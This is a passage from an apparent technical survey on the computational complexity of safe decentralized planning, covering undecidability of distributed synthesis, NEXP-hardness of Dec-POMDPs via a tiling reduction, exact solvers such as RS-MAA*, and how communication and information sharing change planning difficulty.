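A rule may also cover a fixed number of consecutive steps, for example "never open valve 1 within three steps of closing valve 2". Synthesis is still decidable if the programs send each other no messages and no two of them share an input, even though this architecture contains a fork. Suppose we list, at each step, the recent sequences of inputs and outputs that each program could have had. Because the inputs are separate, any sequence on program 1's list can occur together with any sequence on program 2's, so the lists contain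 everything that matters for the rule. Only finitely many combinations of lists are possible, so one must eventually recur, and the programs can then repeat what they did after its first occurrence.

Adding a third program that sees both inputs makes the problem undecidable again. This program can calculate what the other two print, so it can keep a running record of whether they are printing M's configurations correctly. The rule now only has to compare each step with the next. It requires the third program to update the record correctly. The record must never show an error, and the other two programs must never print the halting state. Programs that always obey this rule exist if and only if M never halts. The problem remains undecidable if the programs must have finite memory, as long as there is no set limit on its size.

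The third program only keeps the record, and the world can do this instead. In a Dec-POMDP, the hidden state of the world can hold the record, and a state counts as bad if the record contains an error or an agent has printed the halting state. A joint policy with V = 0 over unlimited time then exists if and only if M never halts. So the problem remains undecidable with just two agents that have separate observations, even when the only requirement is never to enter a bad state.

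### Supervisors that can only forbid

Control engineers met a similar limit in decentralised supervisory control. Each supervisor observes some of the events in a plant, such as a machine starting or a part arriving, and can disable some events but cannot force any to happen. Komenda and Masopust note in *A Bridge between Decentralized and Coordination Control* that it is decidable whether supervisors can enforce safety when nothing else is required of them. Disabling an event never adds behaviour, so if any supervisors can keep the plant safe, supervisors that disable everything they can will also keep it safe. The programs that print M's configurations have no such safe default, because they must print a symbol at every step and any symbol may be wrong.

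A plant in which everything is disabled is usually useless, so engineers also require the plant to be nonblocking, meaning it can always still complete its task. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control on regular languages* (Tripakis, 2004) and *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (Thistle, 2005) proved that, with this requirement, it is undecidable whether suitable supervisors exist.

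It is decidable whether the supervisors can achieve exactly the behaviour a designer specifies. They can if and only if two conditions hold. Events that no supervisor can disable must never break the specification. Whenever any other event would break it, at least one supervisor able to disable that event must know from its own observations that the event is forbidden. Komenda and Masopust report that testing the second condition takes time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of supervisors. If the test fails, a more restrictive behaviour might still work, but looking for one leads back to the undecidable problem.

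Some problems are undecidable even when the agents only observe. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) considers observers that each record some of the events and pool their records afterwards. An algorithm can determine whether one observer's record always shows if a run was legal, but no algorithm can determine whether the pooled records of two or more observers always do. The records have no common timestamps, so the order of events seen by different observers is lost.

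### Lost messages and undecidability

In November 2026 Bollig and colleagues proved that LTL synthesis remains undecidable for two programs that can communicate if messages can get lost. This holds even when the programs exchange messages in rounds, at least one message arrives in every round, and each message can contain everything its sender has seen. The specification in the proof is a pure safety condition.

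Uncertainty about message delivery is enough for the proof, even without separate inputs. In each round, either only program 1's message arrives, only program 2's does, or both do. After r rounds there are 3^r delivery patterns, which form a chain like the one in the lower bound for the generals. Any two neighbouring patterns look the same to one of the programs, which must therefore give the same output in both. This allows a rule about single runs to constrain the whole chain. The specification makes the programs represent a number c by marking a fraction 3^−c of the patterns, so they represent 2 by marking one pattern in nine. With two such numbers, the programs can simulate a counter machine, a type of computer as powerful as a Turing machine.

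Bollig and colleagues also considered all channels whose delivery patterns a finite automaton can describe. They showed that synthesis is decidable for exactly those on which the two programs can repeatedly reach agreement, each time within a fixed number of rounds. For example, synthesis is decidable if the channel always delivers program 1's message in every tenth round, since both programs can then adopt program 1's proposal. It is undecidable if the channel will become perfect at some unknown time, because there is no limit on how long the programs might have to wait.

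*Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) shows that synthesis is decidable if both programs learn from immediate acknowledgements which messages arrived in each round, and at least one message arrives in every round. Without a common clock, however, synthesis can be undecidable even when programs share their complete histories. Gimbert (2022) proved this in *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory Are Undecidable* for controllers that run at their own speeds and exchange everything they know whenever they interact.

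### Setting a limit on memory

These undecidability results for synthesis concern programs with unlimited running time and no preset memory limit. If the running time is fixed, each agent has finitely many possible histories, so there are finitely many joint policies to check, though the search can take an enormous amount of computation. If the memory is fixed, there are finitely many programs even when the running time is unlimited. A finite plant and finite programs have finitely many combined states, so checking every state they can reach covers all future behaviour.

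The number of candidates grows quickly with memory. If two controllers each receive one bit per step and set a valve according to their current memory state, there are 4,096 possible pairs with two memory states each, about 34 million with three, and about 1.1 trillion with four.

Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, translates the specification and the memory limit into a Boolean formula instead of testing pairs of programs one by one. The formula has a solution if and only if suitable programs exist within the limit. It also requires each program to react the same way whenever its local state is the same, so it cannot use information it does not have. A standard solver then looks for a solution, and if there is none, the designer can raise the limit and try again.

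This procedure eventually finds finite programs if any exist, but otherwise runs for ever. Because the general problem is undecidable, there is no way to calculate in advance how much memory would be enough. If four memory states fail, five might still work. Berwanger and colleagues also cite a proof by Janin that some specifications have solutions only with infinite memory, which no real machine has.

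Building one program at a time also reduces the search. Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses (2024), in *Information Flow Guided Synthesis with Unbounded Communication*, wrote that no practical methods were known for synthesising distributed systems. Their method works out which input histories a program must distinguish to avoid a violation. For example, if a receiver has to output each bit one step after a transmitter sees it, the receiver needs to distinguish histories only by their latest bit, and the transmitter must send enough information for that. Their prototype outperformed earlier tools on several benchmarks, but it handles only two components, each with its own specification relating its outputs to the external inputs.

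When synthesis succeeds, it produces programs with a proof that they meet the specification. The proof assumes that the model of the plant and its channels is correct, that a clock keeps the programs synchronized, and that each agent runs the program written for it. As with the valves, programs from two different correct pairs may be unsafe together. In the arbiter, one correct pair could have program 1 grant access at odd steps and program 2 at even steps, while another pair does the reverse. If program 1 from the first pair runs with program 2 from the second, both grant access at every odd step.

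## The NEXP-hardness of planning for separate agents, from 2000

When the agents run for a fixed time, a planner can in principle try every joint policy. In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues worked out how hard this search is for Dec-POMDPs. They asked whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon T (the number of steps) and a number K, any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this yes/no question.

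Their theorem covers horizons shorter than the number of states. With two or more agents, the question is then NEXP-complete. This means that it belongs to NEXP, so an exponential-time computation can write down a proposed solution and check it. It also means that every other NEXP problem can be translated into this one in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

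| Model | Complexity of the yes/no question | Is there a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP: one agent that sees the state | P-complete | Yes |
| POMDP: one agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE, which most researchers doubt |
| Dec-POMDP: two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Provably not |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

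Membership in NEXP is the easier half of the theorem. An agent with two possible observations per step and a horizon of 20 steps has about a million possible histories, so its local policy is a table with about a million entries. The table grows only exponentially with the horizon. Given a policy for each agent, a computer can follow every sequence of observations and add up the expected reward, also in exponential time. This argument needs the limit on the horizon, because a horizon of a billion takes only ten digits to write down but would require a table with about 2^1,000,000,000 entries. The limit also strengthens the other half of the theorem, hardness, because it shows that even problems with short horizons are hard.

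### Why the result needs no conjecture

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already shown in the 1980s that planning for separate agents is NP-hard. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe P ≠ NP, but that nobody has proved it since Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971. Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated the problem as open on 28 November in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

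NEXP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDP planning whether or not P equals NP. A program with exponential time can run any polynomial-time program on that program's own code and then give the opposite answer, so it solves a problem that no polynomial-time program solves. That problem is in EXP, the class of problems with exponential-time algorithms, and everything in EXP is also in NEXP. Because Dec-POMDP planning is NEXP-hard, the problem can be translated into a Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDP planning would then solve it in polynomial time, which is a contradiction.

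This argument would hold even if P = NP. But P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP, and exponential time would then be enough for Dec-POMDP planning. If EXP ≠ NEXP, as most researchers believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time, and the obvious search takes doubly exponential time. For an input of size 10, 2^10 is 1,024, while 2^(2^10) has 309 digits.

### The tiling reduction

To prove the harder half, Bernstein and colleagues started from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The task is to decide whether an n × n grid can be covered with square tiles of a few types while obeying certain rules. One list gives the pairs of types that may sit side by side, another gives the pairs that may sit one above the other, and type 0 must go in the top left corner. The puzzle's description can be very short even when its solution is enormous, since a side of 1,000,000 takes seven digits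 to write but the grid has a trillion squares.

Any such puzzle becomes a Dec-POMDP for two agents as follows:

1. The environment draws two grid positions at random, flipping a fair coin for each bit.
2. Agent 1 sees only the bits of the first position and agent 2 only the bits of the second.
3. Each agent names a tile type for its own position.
4. The environment makes four checks. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same. If the first position is the top left corner, agent 1 must have named type 0. If the first position is directly to the left of the second, the two tiles must be a permitted side-by-side pair. If it is directly above the second, they must be a permitted vertical pair.
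5. The reward is 0 if nothing fails and −1 otherwise.

A local policy must specify a tile for every position the agent might see, so it is a complete tiling of the grid. If a correct tiling exists, both agents can use it and never fail a check. Conversely, if two local policies never fail, the first check ensures that they are the same tiling, and the other three ensure that it obeys the rules. The best expected reward is therefore 0 if the puzzle has a solution and negative if it has none.

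The translation must also be quick, so the Dec-POMDP cannot have a separate state for every pair of positions. Instead, the environment stores only a few facts about how the two positions compare. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. Suppose the coins supply the bits of the two column numbers alternately, lowest bits first. The second column is then one to the right of the first exactly when the pairs of bits are 1-0 zero or more times, then 0-1 once, and equal from then on. The environment needs only a handful of states to recognise this pattern. Doubling the side of the grid adds four coin flips but quadruples the number of positions for which each agent needs an answer.

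### A 4 × 4 grid

Take a grid with four columns and four rows, both numbered from 0, and three tile types, 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that the type must go up by one with each step to the right or down, with 0 following 2. The only solution is then:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

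Each position takes four bits, so the environment flips eight coins. If they come up 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, agent 1 sees the first, third, fifth and seventh, which give column 1, row 2. Agent 2 sees the others, which give column 2, row 2. The agents name types 0 and 1, a permitted side-by-side pair. Agent 1 cannot tell whether agent 2 has the same square, a neighbouring one or one farther away, so its answer has to be right in every case.

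With 16 positions, each agent has 3^16 = 43,046,721 local policies, and there are 3^32, or about 1.85 × 10^15, joint policies. On a grid with 1,024 squares per side, the environment flips 40 coins, and the number of local policies for each agent has about half a million digits.

If the rules instead allow nothing below a tile of type 2, no tiling obeys them, because the top row must still be 0, 1, 2, 0. Every joint policy therefore fails in at least one of the 256 equally likely draws. If both agents keep using the table above, they fail in four, or about 1.6%. A single controller that saw both positions would never fail under the same rules. It could name the same tile twice when the positions coincide, and type 0 followed by type 1 otherwise. The controller needs only a good answer for each pair of positions, whereas the separate agents need one tiling that works for all pairs.

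As with the valves, mixing two good plans is unsafe. If the rules require only that neighbouring tiles differ, the table above is still a solution, and so is a chessboard pattern of types 0 and 1. But if agent 1 uses the table and agent 2 uses the chessboard, they fail in 22 of the 256 draws, or about 8.6%. A policy from Dec-POMDP planning therefore requires a correct model, a common clock, and agents that agree on a plan and follow it, but it doesn't require a message channel.

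### Reading the proof as a result about safety

Bernstein and colleagues stated their theorem in terms of reward, but their construction also applies to safety. If we replace the penalty of −1 with a bad state that the world enters whenever a check fails, the violation probability V is the chance that a check fails. Some joint policy then has V = 0 if and only if the tiling puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether any joint policy guarantees safety is also NEXP-hard.

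Existing proofs already support this reading. In the 2002 journal version of the paper, Bernstein and colleagues point out that all the rewards in their construction are zero or negative, so any chance of a penalty makes the expected total negative. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011; a journal paper from 2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, made a similar change for a different purpose. They added a goal state that the agents reach only if their tiles pass the checks, and concluded that planning to reach a goal is still NEXP-complete.

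Deciding whether some joint policy has V ≤ δ, for a given limit δ, is also NEXP-complete at these horizons. The problem is NEXP-hard because it includes δ = 0 as a special case, and it is in NEXP because a reward of −1 on first entry to a bad state turns it into the original question with K = −δ.

The agents in the construction must name a tile. If they could decline to answer without penalty, they could easily achieve V = 0, just as robots can by never leaving their charging stations. The problem becomes hard again if the designer also requires progress, because the agents reach Goldman and Zilberstein's goal state with certainty only if a correct tiling exists.

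### Complete sensor coverage does not help

In the tiling game, neither agent can see the environment's record of how the two positions compare. Planning might be easier if the agents' combined observations always revealed the full state. Researchers call a model with this property a Dec-MDP. The two-valve plant is an example, since the two alarms together describe the whole situation.

The 2000 paper showed that this makes no difference for three agents. The proof adds a third agent that sees everything but has only one possible action, so it can neither help the others nor tell them what it sees. The paper left the two-agent case open, and the journal version, which added Robert Givan as an author, settled it.

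With two agents there is no bystander to hold the hidden record, so the environment has to compute it after the agents have named their tiles. To do this, it makes each agent repeat its position, bit by bit. An agent might give the wrong position, so at the start the environment picks one bit of each position to remember and shows it only to the other agent. A wrong answer on that bit brings a penalty of −1. The agent does not know which of its bits will be checked, so it can rule out a penalty only by repeating them all correctly. For the 4 × 4 grid, the whole process takes 12 steps.

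So adding sensors until the agents' combined observations reveal the full state does not make planning tractable in general. Tractability depends on whether each agent has that information. If the agents could freely share all their observations, the Dec-MDP would become an ordinary MDP.

### Settling for nearly safe

The tiling proof shows that it is hard to tell V = 0 from a V that may be extremely small. On the 1,024 × 1,024 grid, an unsolvable puzzle guarantees only that the agents fail in at least one of 2^40 draws, about one in a trillion. A designer who would accept one failure in a million might therefore hope that their problem is easier.

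Goldman and Zilberstein summarise *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) as showing that even approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP remains in the NEXP range. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) still cite this result as the state of knowledge in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*.

Rabinovich and colleagues modelled groups of agents as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions several provers who cannot confer. The tiling game has the same form, with the environment as verifier and the agents as provers. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had proved in 1991 that every problem in NEXP has such a protocol with only two provers. In their protocols, provers who defend a false claim have a substantial probability of being caught, however they answer.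 In the tiling game, they might be caught in only one draw in a trillion.

Planners can still look for good policies without a guarantee of how close those policies are to the best. A common method improves one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next agent, until changing any one agent's policy no longer helps. Sinha and colleagues give a version that runs in polynomial time, and they illustrate how the basic method can get stuck. In their example, two agents each choose A or B. They earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. Suppose both start out choosing A 90% of the time. For agent 1, A is then worth 0.8 on average and B is worth −8.4, so it chooses A. Agent 2 does the same, and neither can improve alone, although both would do better if both chose B.

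They address this by making the agents favour high but unlikely rewards early in the search, then phasing this out so that the final policy maximises the ordinary expected reward. The method came close to the best known results on several standard test problems. If such a method finds a policy with V = 2%, a computer can confirm that figure, and the designer has a guarantee. If it finds nothing below 2%, a safer policy may still exist.

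### Easier classes of problem

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for restrictions that make planning easier, the most important of which is independence. Transitions are independent if neither agent's actions affect how the other moves, and observations are independent if neither agent's actions or position affect what the other sees. Two rovers that drive around separately meet both conditions. The first fails if they can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and the second fails if one rover's flashlight changes what the other can see.

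If both conditions hold and the combined observations reveal the full state, the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. This is because an agent's past observations give it no useful information about the other agent, so it needs to know only its own current state and the time. With 16 local states and 10 steps, a local policy has 160 entries. A policy that depended on the agent's whole history would have to cover about 1.1 trillion different histories of length 10.

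| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None, or only that the agents must reach a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations, which together reveal the state | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal and equal costs for all moves | P-complete |
| The same, with several goals, if it never pays an agent to switch goals on the way | P-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations that do not reveal the whole state | Left open in 2004 |

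The P-complete cases are easy because each agent can take the route to its part of the goal with the lowest total penalty for moving. These cases are of little use for avoiding collisions because their rewards consist only of a penalty for each move and a bonus for finishing at a goal. They cannot include a penalty for two robots that meet on the way.

The NP-complete class does allow such a penalty, but the certain-safety question remains hard there. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ is NP-complete. In the corresponding game, two agents each receive a random country and choose a colour for it. The state is bad if they give one country two colours, or two neighbouring countries the same colour. They can achieve V = 0 exactly when the map has a valid colouring. This is the tiling game again, except that the model has to list every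 country as a state, so the agents' tables are no longer exponentially larger than the problem itself.

Limits above zero add a further complication. If the process stops at the first collision, its transitions are no longer independent, because one robot's position can stop the other. A planner can instead let the process continue and give a reward of −1 for every step the robots spend in a bad state. The expected number of bad steps is never smaller than V, so keeping it below δ also keeps V below δ. The resulting plan may be more cautious than necessary.

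NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. On a computer with 2 GB of memory, the algorithms in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) found optimal policies for test problems that included robots meeting on an 8 × 8 grid.

### How far exact solvers get

The theorem concerns the worst case, and an engineer could reasonably object that real warehouses do not encode tiling puzzles. How well actual solvers perform partly tests this objection. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) describes RS-MAA∗ as the best exact solver for Dec-POMDPs. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it.

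RS-MAA∗ builds a joint policy one decision at a time, choosing an action for one agent after one history, then for the next history. Earlier solvers in the same family chose the actions for all histories of a given length at once, which gave them a vast number of options at each stage. To decide which partial policies to pursue, RS-MAA∗ calculates how well each could do if the agents pooled their observations at some point. Real agents cannot do this, so the estimate is never too low, and the solver can safely discard a partial policy whose estimate is worse than the value of a complete policy it has already found. But the estimate can be far too high. In the two-valve plant, controllers that pooled their observations would never fail, while the best separate controllers fail 25% of the time.

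The solver also groups histories that provably call for the same action. Grouping helps greatly on DecTiger, a standard test in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. Each agent can listen, which gives an unreliable clue, or open a door, and they do best if they open the treasure door together. RS-MAA∗ solved eight steps of DecTiger in 2 seconds with grouping, but ran out of memory at seven steps without it.

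Koops and colleagues gave each run one hour and 16 GB of memory. The table compares RS-MAA∗ with GMAA∗-ICE, the previous leader, using each solver's standard settings:

| Test problem | Longest horizon, GMAA∗-ICE | Longest horizon, RS-MAA∗ | Time for RS-MAA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxPushing | 4 | 4 | 9 seconds |
| Grid3x3 | 5 | 6 | 12 seconds |
| Mars | 4 | 9 | 160 seconds |
| DecTiger | 6 | 12 | 762 seconds |
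| Recycling | 80 | 1,500 | 113 seconds |

Solving DecTiger for twelve steps is impressive, given that the number of joint policies has 3,908 digits. The objection is therefore partly right, since solvers can find the best policy while examining only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. But the difficulty depends heavily on the problem. Recycling is easy because the number of groups of histories stays constant however long the horizon. That number does not stay constant in BoxPushing, where RS-MAA∗ ran out of memory at five steps, though a setting tuned to the problem solved it in 6 seconds. Ten steps is ten seconds of work for a robot that makes one decision per second, and Koops and colleagues write that horizons of ten or less are already challenging on many of the test problems.

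These tests also measure reward, and a safety proof needs more precision. RS-MAA∗ uses floating-point numbers and compares probabilities and rewards with a tolerance of 10^−12. One bad draw on the 1,024 × 1,024 grid has a probability of about 9 × 10^−13, which is below that tolerance. A computed V of zero therefore needs a separate check that no possible sequence of events leads to a bad state.

In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) gave up exact optimality to reach longer horizons. One of their algorithms finds good policies. Another calculates an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, by assuming that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. This limit is also useful for safety. With a reward of −1 for entering a bad state, an upper limit of −0.03 would prove that no joint policy can bring V below 3%. The designer would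 then know that more planning wouldn't help and that the plant needs a better channel or different equipment.

### Finding a plan and checking one

NEXP-hardness applies to finding joint policies or deciding whether suitable ones exist. Checking a known policy can be far easier. On the 4 × 4 grid, each of the two agents' policies is a table with 16 entries. Only 53 of the 256 draws trigger any check, so a person could verify the plan by hand in a few minutes, even though it is one of 1.85 × 10^15 candidates.

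The same is true of larger problems when the policies are explicit tables. A checker has to consider every pair of histories that can occur together, and the number of such pairs is at most the product of the lengths of the two tables, so the work is polynomial in the size of the plan. But the plan may be exponentially larger than the description of the problem, as it is for the 1,024 × 1,024 grid, where each table has more than a million entries. Policies with a small fixed memory avoid this because they stay short however long the horizon is.

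A guarantee therefore does not require an algorithm that can plan for every Dec-POMDP. An engineer, a heuristic search or an AI system can propose a plan, and a separate program can check it against the model. Designers can also change the environment and its rules, which the theorem treats as fixed. For example, they can make a warehouse's aisles one-way, and then a safe plan may be obvious.

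## What communication changes, from 2002

The NEXP-hardness proof concerns agents that exchange no messages while they act. Pynadath and Tambe (2011; a journal paper from 2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, worked out how much easier planning becomes when they can. Their model, COM-MTDP, adds to the Dec-POMDP a set of possible messages for each agent and a cost for sending them. Each step has two phases:

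1. Every agent receives its observation and chooses a message.
2. Every agent receives all the messages and chooses its action.

A local policy therefore has two parts, one for messages and one for actions. Messages change what the agents know but do not directly affect the world. They arrive instantly and intact, and all the agents know this, so the content of every message becomes common knowledge, which the generals could never achieve by messenger.

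The table gives the complexity of deciding whether any joint policy earns at least K. The columns describe what the agents observe, and the rows describe what messages cost.

| | Each agent sees the state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave part of the state hidden | Nobody observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
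| General communication (any cost) | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free communication | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

Planning with general communication is no easier in the worst case than planning without it, because the penalty for sending a message may be so high that no message is ever worth sending, which leaves an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Free communication helps only in the two middle columns. It doesn't help in the first column because each agent can already see everything the others could tell it, or in the last because the agents observe nothing and so have nothing to report. A plan for agents that observe nothing is a list of actions for each agent, so it is short and easy to check.

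Pynadath and Tambe point out that switching off all of a team's sensors makes planning easier, reducing its complexity from NEXP to NP, but would normally make the team perform worse. The two-valve plant is an exception because, without messages, controllers that ignore their alarms can do as well as any others.

Even P-complete problems can be too large to solve, because the algorithms take time polynomial in the number of world states. Five robots on an 8 × 8 grid have about 1.07 billion combinations of positions.

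### How free messages turn a team into one agent

The proof for free communication first shows that agents lose nothing by broadcasting exactly what they see:

1. Suppose a team earns K with some other way of using messages, such as silence, summaries or even lies.
2. Let every agent broadcast its latest observation at every step instead. Each agent then knows everything that the others have seen.
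3. Each agent also knows the old policies, so it can calculate which messages the team would have sent and which action it would have taken itself.
4. If every agent takes that action, the team still earns K.

The designer therefore needs to consider only teams that share everything. All the agents in such a team have the same history, so a single policy can map that history to a joint action, and each agent carries out its own part. The problem is then a POMDP in which each observation combines all the agents' observations and each action combines all their actions. If the pooled observations reveal the state, it is an MDP.

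The result also applies to safety. If the reward is −1 on first entry to a bad state, deciding whether some joint policy has V ≤ δ is in PSPACE under free communication. The problem can therefore be solved in exponential time, whereas the obvious search for separate agents takes doubly exponential time.

The agents still need an agreed plan. Suppose both controllers in the plant see both alarms. When both alarms are on, one design opens only valve 1 and another opens only valve 2. Each design works perfectly on its own, but if the two controllers come from different designs, either both valves open or neither does. The plant then fails whenever both alarms are on, which is 25% of the time, just as if the controllers could not communicate.

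### One bit, in time or late

Sharing everything is enough, but the task may require less. In the plant, one bit per hour is enough to reduce V from 25% to 0. Controller 2 reports whether its alarm is on and keeps valve 2 closed, and controller 1 opens valve 1 exactly when both alarms are on.

The bit can help in a given hour only if it arrives before controller 1 sets its valve. If the alarms are independent from one hour to the next, a late bit doesn't help in the next hour either, because the old setting of alarm 2 gives no information about the new one. The chance of failure then stays at 25% every hour, however reliably the late bits arrive.

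Late information is useful when the world changes slowly. Suppose each alarm keeps its setting from one hour to the next with probability 90%, independently of the other, and each controller learns the other's alarm one hour late. Any pair of fixed policies fails in at least one of the four combinations of alarms, but the controllers can choose which one. They pick the pair that fails only if both alarms have changed since the last report, which has a probability of 10% × 10% = 1%. Longer delays make the old settings less informative:

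| Delay before each controller learns the other's alarm | Lowest chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 hour | 1% |
| 2 hours | 3.2% |
| 5 hours | 11.3% |
| 10 hours | 19.9% |
| Never learns it | 25% |

Both controllers have to learn the old settings. If only controller 2 sends reports, they have less information in common, and the best they can do with a one-hour delay is 5%.

### When messages have a price

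Goldman and Zilberstein studied the case between no communication and free communication. Their model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, gives the agents an alphabet of messages, each with a cost, and a null message that costs nothing. The agents act, observe and then decide whether to communicate. When one agent starts an exchange, both share what they have observed, and the team incurs the cost once.

For problems in which the agents' pooled observations reveal the state, they proved that if all messages carry the same penalty, no language is better than reporting observations. Promises, instructions and feedback add nothing, and an agent that communicates need only send its latest observation. This changes if some messages carry a smaller penalty. Two robots trying to meet might reduce the penalty by sending one coordinate instead of two, or only their distance from a landmark.

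Direct messages are also a special case of acting and observing. Goldman and Zilberstein show this by adding one bit to the state of the world, which switches between an acting mode and a talking mode. In talking mode, an agent's action is to name its observation, and the other agent then observes this message. A model without explicit messages can therefore still include a communication channel.

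In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011; a journal paper from 2008), Goldman and Zilberstein divided a team's problem into smaller ones by letting agents exchange information at a penalty. At each exchange, the agents learn the full state, and each gets a policy to follow alone until the next exchange. If these policies only direct agents to local goals, and neither agent affects how the other moves or what it sees, planning takes polynomial time. But the result may be worse than the best joint policy, because the method restricts what the agents can do between exchanges.

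Penalising messages in the team's reward is risky for safety. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a failure at the plant and c for a message. Controller 2 needs to send a message only when its alarm is on, since silence can mean "off". The average message penalty is then c/2 per hour, and the expected failure penalty falls by 1/4, so messaging raises the expected reward only if c is below 1/2. If c is higher, the policy with the highest expected reward never sends a message and leaves a 25% risk of failure. STEAM, a teamwork program that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, uses a similar rule. When an agent sees that the team has reached its goal, it tells the others only if the probability of confusion times the penalty for confusion exceeds the penalty for the message. A designer who needs V ≤ δ should impose that limit separately and minimise message penalties within it.

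### Planning from what everyone knows

In the delayed-sharing model, every agent learns all the others' observations and actions a fixed number of steps late. In the plant with hourly reports, for example, each controller knows the old settings of both alarms but the new setting of only its own, and it has to choose a policy that fits the other controller's choice.

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gave a general method for such problems, the common-information approach. The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents share. At each step the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. In the plant, if both alarms were off an hour ago, the coordinator prescribes "keep your valve closed" to both controllers. If both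 were on, it prescribes "open if your alarm is on" to controller 1 and "open if your alarm is off" to controller 2, which fails only if both alarms have since turned off.

Nobody has to build the coordinator, because its choices depend only on information that every agent has. Each agent can calculate all the prescriptions and apply its own. For planning, the coordinator is a single decision-maker whose problem is a POMDP. It needs only one belief, which covers the state of the world and everything the agents privately remember. This avoids the endless beliefs about each other's beliefs that make the general problem difficult.

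The method also reduces the search. In the smallest example that Nayyar and colleagues give, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit and choose between two actions, which gives 256 pairs of policies to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately, with 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so it compares only 32 pairs. In the plant with hourly reports, where the controllers share two old bits, the number of pairs to compare for one hour's decision falls from 65,536 to 64.

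*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier uses of the same idea for particular patterns of sharing, including pooling information at regular intervals. The right summary of the past was hard to find. Hans Witsenhausen had proposed a form for the best policies under delayed sharing, but Varaiya and Walrand found a counterexample with two controllers, three steps and a delay of two. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) works through the counterexample.

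The problem becomes hard again as the delay grows. If the delay is one step, an agent that receives one bit per step has two possible private histories, so there are four possible prescriptions for a valve. With a delay of five steps, there are 32 histories and about 4.3 billion prescriptions. If the agents never share anything, a prescription has to cover an agent's whole history, and the coordinator has to solve the original Dec-POMDP.

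### How much sharing is enough

Recent work has looked for conditions under which partial sharing makes planning provably easier. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves hardness results which indicate that sharing alone is not enough. The observations must also be informative, which means roughly that different situations produce noticeably different observations. For problems that meet both conditions, the paper gives planning and learning algorithms that run in quasi-polynomial time, typically a function like n^(log n). With logarithms to base 2 and n = 1,000, this is about 10^30, compared with about 10^301 for 2^n. This improvement does not by itself make large problems practical.

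In that work the pattern of sharing is fixed. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, keep a fixed baseline of sharing but let the agents choose what else to share, with a penalty for doing so. They found that tractability depends on whether the baseline is quasi-classical. A baseline is quasi-classical if, whenever agent 1's action can affect what agent 2 later observes, agent 2 also knows everything agent 1 knew when it acted.

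Sharing everything one step late meets this condition, because by the time an action has affected anyone else's observations, the others have received the information behind it. A two-step delay usually violates the condition, because agent 2 sees the effects of an action one step before it receives that information. The plant meets the condition with any delay, since the valves do not affect the alarms.

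Liu and colleagues show that learning when to communicate is intractable in general when the baseline is not quasi-classical. For quasi-classical baselines, they give further conditions under which the additional messages preserve the structure, and they prove quasi-polynomial bounds for several examples. If those conditions fail, the problem can become hard again. Extra communication can therefore make planning harder, partly because an agent's decision to send a message may depend on its private information.

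Their algorithms are designed to find a joint policy whose expected reward is within some ε of the best. For safety, this means a violation probability within ε of the lowest possible. If the best policy has V = 0 and ε is 1%, the computed policy may fail once in a hundred runs. An algorithm that learns by trial and error also needs a simulator or a setting where failures do no harm, since it may enter bad states while learning.

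### When actions affect contact

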